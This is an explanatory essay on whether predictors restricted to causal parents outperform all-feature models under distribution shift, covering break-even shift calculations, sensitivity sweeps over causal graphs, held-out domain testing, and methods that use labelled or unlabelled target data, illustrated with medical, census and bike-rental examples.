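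The asthma case is a strong argument for thinking about causes, but a poor example of a parent-only predictor outperforming one that uses all features. Asthma is a cause of death here, so removing the effects of death from the model wouldn't help. Suppose that the risk of death without intensive care is 10 per cent for most patients and 20 per cent for those with asthma, and that intensive care reduces any risk by three quarters. If every patient with asthma receives it, 5 per cent of them die. A model that includes asthma but not the treatment would then predict a 5 per cent risk for a patient with asthma who is sent home, when the true risk is 20 per cent.

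The problem is that a cause, the treatment, is missing from the data. If it were recorded, both the parent-only and the all-feature predictor could use it. Their predictions would still depend on the assumption that intensive care works equally well for patients with and without asthma, because every patient with asthma in the data received it. The case also includes no measured outcomes for patients treated at home, so it can't show which predictor would have been more accurate for them.

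### The 2008 change of record system

The other medical case does involve a measured shift. Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. But models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into a single clinical concept. Nastl and Hardt write that this could count as empirical support for causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships.

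A simpler explanation is that grouping made the features mean the same thing before and after the change. If the new system records blood pressure under a different code, a model trained on the old code fails whether blood pressure is a cause or an effect of the patient's condition. A parent-only predictor built on raw codes could fail in the same way. The case shows that strong shifts occur in real medical records, but not how wrong lists or missing causes affect prediction, since nobody compared sets of causal and non-causal features.

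The same database would allow that comparison. Nastl and Hardt's hospital-mortality task uses it but splits the patients by type of insurance. Splitting them at 2008 instead would provide a natural intervention, which Salaudeen and colleagues recommend for new benchmarks, giving a pandemic as an example. To test the value of a causal graph and not just of consistent coding, one would first have to group the measurements for both predictors.

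### CAFE on census data

The most recent candidate is *CAFE*, the 2026 method that builds new features with the help of an approximate causal graph. Its developers tested it on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks from US census surveys. They compared it with the raw features and with GRFG, a similar feature-building method that doesn't use a graph. The scores are F1, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect, first in the training domain and then in the test domain:

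| Shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

In the two geographic shifts, CAFE does slightly worse than the raw features in California and clearly better in the new state. This pattern is expected beyond a break-even point, and it is the closest these cases come to a real counterexample. In the shift over time, CAFE is already ten points ahead in the training year, so its later lead may largely reflect a better model.

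The comparison with GRFG is less informative than it looks. If the score is an average over the two classes, as in CAFE's main experiments, a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.375 when that answer is right for 60 per cent of people. GRFG scored 0.37 and 0.39, which suggests that it had started giving nearly everyone the same answer. Unstable constructed features could cause this just as well as spurious correlations.

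None of the models in the table is a parent-only predictor. CAFE groups the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others, and favours the causes when it builds new features, but it can still use all of them. Its success suggests that a causal graph can be useful on real data, but does not show that a predictor should discard the non-causal features. Testing a version of CAFE with randomly grouped features on the same three shifts would show how much of the benefit comes from the graph.

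CAFE's developers also ran tests that come closer to separating the possible explanations. To study graph errors, they sorted the learned graphs by structural Hamming distance from the correct one. The average score fell from 0.798 for graphs with a distance of at most 2 to 0.728 for those above 8. The worst graphs still scored 2.4 per cent higher than random groups, while the best scored 12.4 per cent higher.

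In a test of missing causes on a simulated industrial dataset, CAFE's lead over GRFG was 4.3 per cent with one true parent removed and 1.2 per cent with three removed. A final test altered the coefficients of the target's own mechanism. CAFE kept its advantage in robustness when the changes had a magnitude of 0.1 or 0.3, but lost it at 0.5.

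## Can the break-even point be checked before deployment?

An analyst can partly check before deployment which predictor will do better at a particular hospital. Benchmark results can't determine this, because it depends on the analyst's own graph and on how that hospital differs from the ones in the training data. The training data are enough to work out how strong a given kind of shift would have to be for the causal-feature predictor to do better, and records from the new hospital give some evidence about the actual shift.

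### A sweep over doubtful edges

With training data alone, an analyst can run a sensitivity sweep, which repeats the comparison for every version of the graph that seems plausible:

1. List the doubtful arrows and the kinds of shift that might occur.
2. Delete or add each doubtful arrow, alone and in combination, and note which features each version of the graph names as parents.
3. Refit the parent-only predictor for each version and record its in-distribution cost K on patients held out from the fit.
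4. Compute the shift that would repay this cost.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* shows why refitting the equations matters. Adding or reversing arrows changed nothing when the original equations were kept, because those equations still used only the true parents.

For the last step, suppose that a shift moves the features by δ in a direction v and leaves the target where it was. With the second hospital's questionnaire, v is 1 for the cough and everything downstream of it, and 0 for the other features. A linear model with coefficients b then makes predictions that are off by δ(b·v), so the two models break even when

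$$\delta^2 = \frac{K}{(b_{\text{all}} \cdot v)^2 - (b_G \cdot v)^2}$$

b_all belongs to the all-feature predictor and b_G to the model refitted under graph G. If the denominator is zero or negative, the refitted model relies on the shifted features at least as much as the all-feature predictor does, and no shift of this kind makes up for its lost accuracy. K measures the combined effect of the missing parents directly, so we don't need the strength of each one, as we did in the earlier tolerance formula.

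As an example, add physical inactivity (A) to the lung disease. In truth it is an effect of the disease, equal to Y plus noise with variance 4, but the analyst isn't sure of this. The analyst also has doubts about the arrow from smoking and the direction of the cough arrow. The all-feature predictor gives the cough a weight of 0.44 and inactivity a weight of 0.11, and its error is 0.44. The last three columns show the break-even shift for three possible shifts:

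| Features named as parents | In-distribution cost | Cough shifts | Inactivity shifts | Both shift equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, S | 0.56 | 1.68 | 6.71 | 1.34 |
| D | 1.56 | 2.81 | 11.22 | 2.24 |
| D, S, A | 0.36 | 1.34 | never | 1.15 |
| D, S, C | 0.06 | never | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| D, A | 0.89 | 2.12 | never | 2.12 |

If the analyst expects only the cough questionnaire to change, the arrow from smoking is worth investigating before the one from inactivity, because omitting smoking raises the break-even shift from 1.68 to 2.81, whereas wrongly including inactivity lowers it to 1.34. The graph that lists the cough as a parent adds the least error when nothing shifts, but it is the only one whose predictor can never beat the all-features model if the cough shifts.

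The sweep can't show which column applies to the next hospital or how close to break-even it will be, because the data doesn't include that hospital.

It can't settle the direction of an arrow either. Suppose that dust and smoking make people inactive and that inactivity in turn worsens the disease. With normally distributed noise and suitable coefficients, this graph fits the training data exactly as well as the true one. But if inactivity then rises by 8 for some outside reason (about three standard deviations), the errors are very different:

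| Inactivity is really | D, S | D, S, A | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect of the disease | 1.00 | 3.36 | 1.23 |
| A cause of the disease | 3.56 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second row the shift also raises the target, so the break-even formula no longer applies.

Such a sweep can follow the advice in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026), which recommends choosing the plausible ranges before running the analysis and separating conclusions that come from the data from those that come only from assumptions. The paper also removes each source site in turn, which is especially informative when there are few sites. In the lung example, K and the coefficients come from data, while v is an assumption.

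Earlier papers have also solved for the shift instead of assuming one. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that pushes its performance past a permitted threshold. The break-even shift is such a measure if the threshold is the parent-only predictor's error. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest perturbation of the observed data that raises a model's error by a set amount, and uses it to compare models and features.

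*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents another method, in which the user names the mechanism that changes as a conditional distribution, such as cough scores given the disease. The method then searches the existing data for the subgroup on which a change in that distribution would hurt the model most. It doesn't require a linear model, but it only reweights patients already in the data, so it can't represent a questionnaire that produces higher scores than any recorded.

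### Holding out whole domains

An analyst with data from several hospitals can leave out one hospital at a time, train both predictors on the rest, and compare them on the hospital left out. Unlike the sweep, this measures the effect of real shifts, including ones nobody thought to list.

The number of domains limits what such a test can show. Suppose the parent-only predictor loses at all nine hospitals tested. If the next hospital is a random draw from the same population, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance that the parent-only predictor wins there is still 28 per cent. If the next hospital is unusual, the bound doesn't apply. Londschien and colleagues ran into this problem when they used leave-one-out testing to set the amount of protection and got too little for the most dissimilar databases.

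Recent work on images suggests that held-out domains are a weak guide even to simpler choices than this one. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a model's training settings. The ordinary way picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples pooled from all source domains. The alternative keeps the best 16 of 64 settings by that measure, then picks the one with the highest and most even accuracy when whole source domains are left out.

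Zaveri settled the details of the alternative rule using two image collections, then tested it on two others with 14 target domains. The rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.097 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Accuracy rose in five domains and fell in nine, with changes ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The result shows that a sensible-looking rule can work as intended on the source domains and still bring no reliable gain on new ones, though the interval is wide enough that holding out domains could still have a modest benefit.

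Good performance in one new domain may also be weak evidence of good performance in the next. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 image models on pictures from swallowed capsule cameras at a Norwegian hospital and tested them on data from Germany and Delhi. The models' ranking in Norway agreed well with their ranking in Germany but only weakly with their ranking in Delhi, and the German and Delhi rankings agreed only weakly with each other. The best model in Norway also ranked first on one external dataset but in the middle on the other.

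Neither study compared feature sets, and a parent-only predictor differs from an all-feature one more systematically than two image models differ from each other. Still, an analyst who tests both predictors at a single outside hospital learns mostly how they compare at that hospital.

### With labelled patients from the new hospital

Known outcomes for some patients at the new hospital allow a direct comparison. In the original lung example, without inactivity, the number of patients needed depends on how far the shift is from break-even. The table shows how many it takes for the expected difference in squared error to reach two standard errors, if all noise is normal:

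| Shift in cough scores | All-feature error minus parent-only error | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 24 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 2,688 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 56 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 8 |

Near the break-even shift of 1.41, it takes thousands of patients to tell which model predicts better, but choosing the wrong one adds very little error. At a shift of 3, where the wrong choice adds a lot of error, eight patients are enough.

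Kostin and colleagues study this problem for many candidate feature sets at once. The candidates depend on what the analyst knows about the graph and the shift. If both are known and there are no hidden common causes, the only candidate is the stable blanket. In their skin-cancer example, the analyst knows the graph but not whether one symptom has shifted, so the two candidates are the causes alone and the causes plus that symptom. If the graph is uncertain too, the candidates include the largest possibly stable sets under each plausible graph. An analyst who knows nothing has to consider every subset of the features. The procedure also always includes the all-feature model, in case the shift is weak.

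The key quantity is the risk margin, which is a candidate's error in the target domain minus the error of the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that an analyst can exploit the best candidate when every other candidate's margin Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n_Q}$$

where n_Q is the number of labelled target samples and the symbol means "at least a constant times". The logarithm makes large collections affordable. A sweep over k doubtful arrows produces up to 2^k feature sets, but the required margin grows only in proportion to k.

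They also prove that, with two candidates and a margin below a constant divided by n_Q, every algorithm has some fixed chance of an excess error of at least an eighth of the margin, even with unlimited source data. An algorithm that must pick one of the two can do as badly as the worse one. So when the margin is this small, no method can reliably benefit from the better candidate. The proof covers only two candidates, and whether the logarithm is necessary for larger collections is still an open question.

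The positive result requires plentiful source data, features that do not differ too much between domains, and a best candidate that is close to the best linear model for the target. The parent-only predictor in the lung example fails the last condition near the break-even shift. A model fitted at the second hospital would learn the questionnaire's offset and reach an error of 0.5, while the parent-only predictor's error is 1. Near that shift, the theorem therefore does not improve on the table's figure of thousands of patients.

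### The two-step procedure

The procedure starts by fitting one model per candidate set on source data and splitting the labelled target data into halves.

The first step guards against predicting worse than a model that ignores the source data. It fits a new regression to the first half of the target data and keeps only the candidates whose predictions are within a distance of order d/n_Q of that regression's, where d is the number of features. The threshold is of this order because the new regression's error is roughly that large. If no candidate is close enough, the procedure uses the new regression.

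The second step uses the other half to combine the surviving models into a weighted average, giving more weight to those with lower error. It then drops every model whose predictions are too far from the average's, forms a new average from the rest, and repeats this until there are no more models to drop. If a round would drop every remaining model, it returns the one closest to the average.

The procedure can exploit small margins because it averages the candidates instead of picking the one with the lowest error on the target data. The guarantee for picking one candidate out of M has an error term of order √(log M/n_Q), while the guarantee for a good averaging method has one of order log M/n_Q. With 16 candidates and 100 labelled patients, these terms are 0.17 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

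In linear models, larger shifts make the task easier. Only an unstable set's error grows with the shift t, so the gap between its error and a stable set's grows with t², and the number of labels needed falls as 1/t². In the earlier example with two parents and two children, the all-feature model's error is 0.17 lower than that of the model using the parents and the unshifted child when there is no shift. The two errors are equal at t = 1.22, and the all-feature model's is 3.83 higher at t = 6.

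A large shift doesn't help with every choice, though. The parents alone do worse than the parents with the unshifted child by ½ at every t. Labels from a strongly shifted hospital therefore make it no easier to detect that a harmless symptom was left out, although they make it quick to detect a harmful one.

Simulations of this example show the same pattern with only four or eight labelled samples. At small shifts the procedure followed the all-feature model, and at large ones it matched the model using the parents and the unshifted child, even when the candidates were all 16 feature subsets. At medium shifts with four samples, it did worse than the best stable model, and its performance declined as the collection of candidates grew. Causal knowledge that narrows the collection is therefore most useful at medium shifts, when there are too few labels to rule out the bad candidates.

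### Results on real data

The clearest real test uses a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarising filters and sensors whose causal graph is known from its construction. Kostin and colleagues predicted one sensor reading from eight other variables. They trained on three domains with 10,000 samples each and tested on a fourth, in which an intervention caused a strong shift. They left out some of the tunnel's variables, which acted as hidden common causes.

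The all-feature model trained on source data had the highest error, above both anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. A cautious causal feature set thus outperformed the full set in a real physical system, though under an intervention that the researchers chose for its strength. Their two-step procedure reached a low error with few labels, and with more labels it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error.

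In a second experiment, the task was to predict the brightness of the light from photographs taken inside the tunnel, and the candidates were 21 models instead of feature sets. Picking the candidate with the lowest error sometimes did worse than training on the target labels alone. Among the methods that used target labels, only the two-step procedure moved successfully from the best candidate to the target-trained model as the number of labels grew.

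In a third experiment, on gene activity in single cells, invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, so the researchers used all 512 subsets of nine genes as candidates. Since the graph contributed nothing, that experiment tests the averaging method more than causal knowledge.

In all three, the researchers set the two cut-offs for "close" by a rule of thumb that worked well but isn't guaranteed to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Someone using the procedure at a hospital would have to do the same.

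A hospital with enough labeled data of its own doesn't need to choose a source model. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes for intensive care. A hospital with very few local patients should use the external model unchanged, one with more should refit that model to local data, and one with many patients should train on local data alone. A causal graph matters mainly in the first regime and perhaps in the second.

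### With unlabelled records only

Often a hospital has its patients' features long before it knows their outcomes. Zuo and Wang propose using these features to decide which ones to trust. Their algorithm needs many training environments, and it works as follows:

1. Fit one model per candidate feature set on all the training data together.
2. For each training environment, compute a summary of the features, such as their means, standard deviations and correlations, and record every model's error there.
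3. Train a selector that takes the summary and chooses a model, or a weighted average of models, so that the average error is as low as possible.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from the unlabelled features and apply the selector.

The algorithm works without a causal graph, but a proxy must have stopped working in some of the training environments. Otherwise, the selector can't learn the warning signs.

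In the running example, where X is a proxy for the unmeasured cause C₁, the selector's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for always dropping it. It did as well when the training shifts were half as strong as the strongest test shifts. When no training environment had a shift, its error was 2.42, the same as for always keeping the proxy. With only five training environments per kind of shift and very noisy outcomes, it did worse than always keeping the proxy (2.80 against 2.49).

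### Two shifts that look the same

No selector of this kind can choose correctly under two shifts that look identical in the features but require different choices. Noise on the unmeasured cause C₁ and noise on its proxy X are such a pair. Zuo and Wang show that both raise the variance of X by the same amount and leave its covariance with the measured cause C₂ unchanged.

With added noise of variance 4 and models trained on unshifted data, their formulas give these errors:

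| Where the noise is | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| On the unmeasured cause C₁ | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| On the proxy X | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In the first case, the extra variation in X reflects real variation in the target, so the proxy has become more useful, while in the second it is unrelated to the target. Neither more unlabelled patients nor a more flexible model would help tell the cases apart, because any method that uses only the features must give the same result for both hospitals. The same ambiguity arises when the mean of C₁ or of X changes.

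An analyst in this position can still compare the two possible mistakes. Wrongly keeping the proxy raises the error by 0.5 and wrongly dropping it raises it by 3.5, so dropping it makes sense only if the noise is more than 87.5 per cent likely to be on the proxy. Collecting a few outcomes would be better, because the error from predicting with C₂ alone is three times as large in one case as in the other. About twenty labelled patients would be enough to tell the cases apart roughly 95 per cent of the time.

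Zuo and Wang also give a condition that rules out the problem in linear models with shifted means or added noise. Any two shifts that affect the measured features in the same way must also have the same effect on the target's mean and on its covariance with those features. Checking this condition requires knowing which interventions are possible, so it again depends on causal knowledge about the new domain.

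### Bike rentals and census incomes

Their first application predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each of 730 days counts as an environment. The second predicts the logarithm of income from census records, with each state as an environment. There, 590 feature columns make it impossible to try every subset, so the algorithm learns a weight for each column instead. The comparison includes a fully adaptive model, in which every coefficient can change with the summary of the environment. The mean squared errors were:

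| Method | Bike rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
| Zuo and Wang's feature selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Fully adaptive model | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

For bike rentals, choosing features by day reduced the error by about 4 per cent relative to least squares, and full adaptation reduced it by 13 per cent. Invariant causal prediction did badly because it found no stable feature set and predicted the average every time, so its result doesn't show how well a correct parent set would predict. For income, the improvement over least squares was 0.4 per cent, small compared with the variation between groups of states.

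Full adaptation looks better in both columns, but it is riskier in unfamiliar places. With a fixed list of averages and proportions in place of the learned summary of each state, the adaptive model's error on income rose to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The adaptive model's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for feature selection and 0.78 for least squares. A method that only chooses among fixed models is safer because it can't do worse than the worst of them.

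An analyst who trusts part of a causal graph can require the selector to keep certain features in every candidate set. In simulations with a correctly chosen cause, this lowered the error when outcomes were noisy and data were scarce, but otherwise made little difference. Zuo and Wang warn that a wrong constraint can do harm, because the selector must keep the feature even where it makes predictions worse. They didn't simulate a wrong constraint, but the lung example illustrates the problem. If the analyst wrongly treats the cough as a cause, every candidate set includes it, and when cough scores shift by 3, the best available error is 2.75 instead of 1. Requiring a true cause can also do harm if it is correlated with an unmeasured cause, as dust was with unrecorded smoking.

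Leaving a true cause off the list of required features does much less damage than leaving it out of a parent-only predictor, because the selector can still choose it. An analyst who uses the graph only to constrain a selector can therefore use a much shorter list, limited to nearly certain causes.
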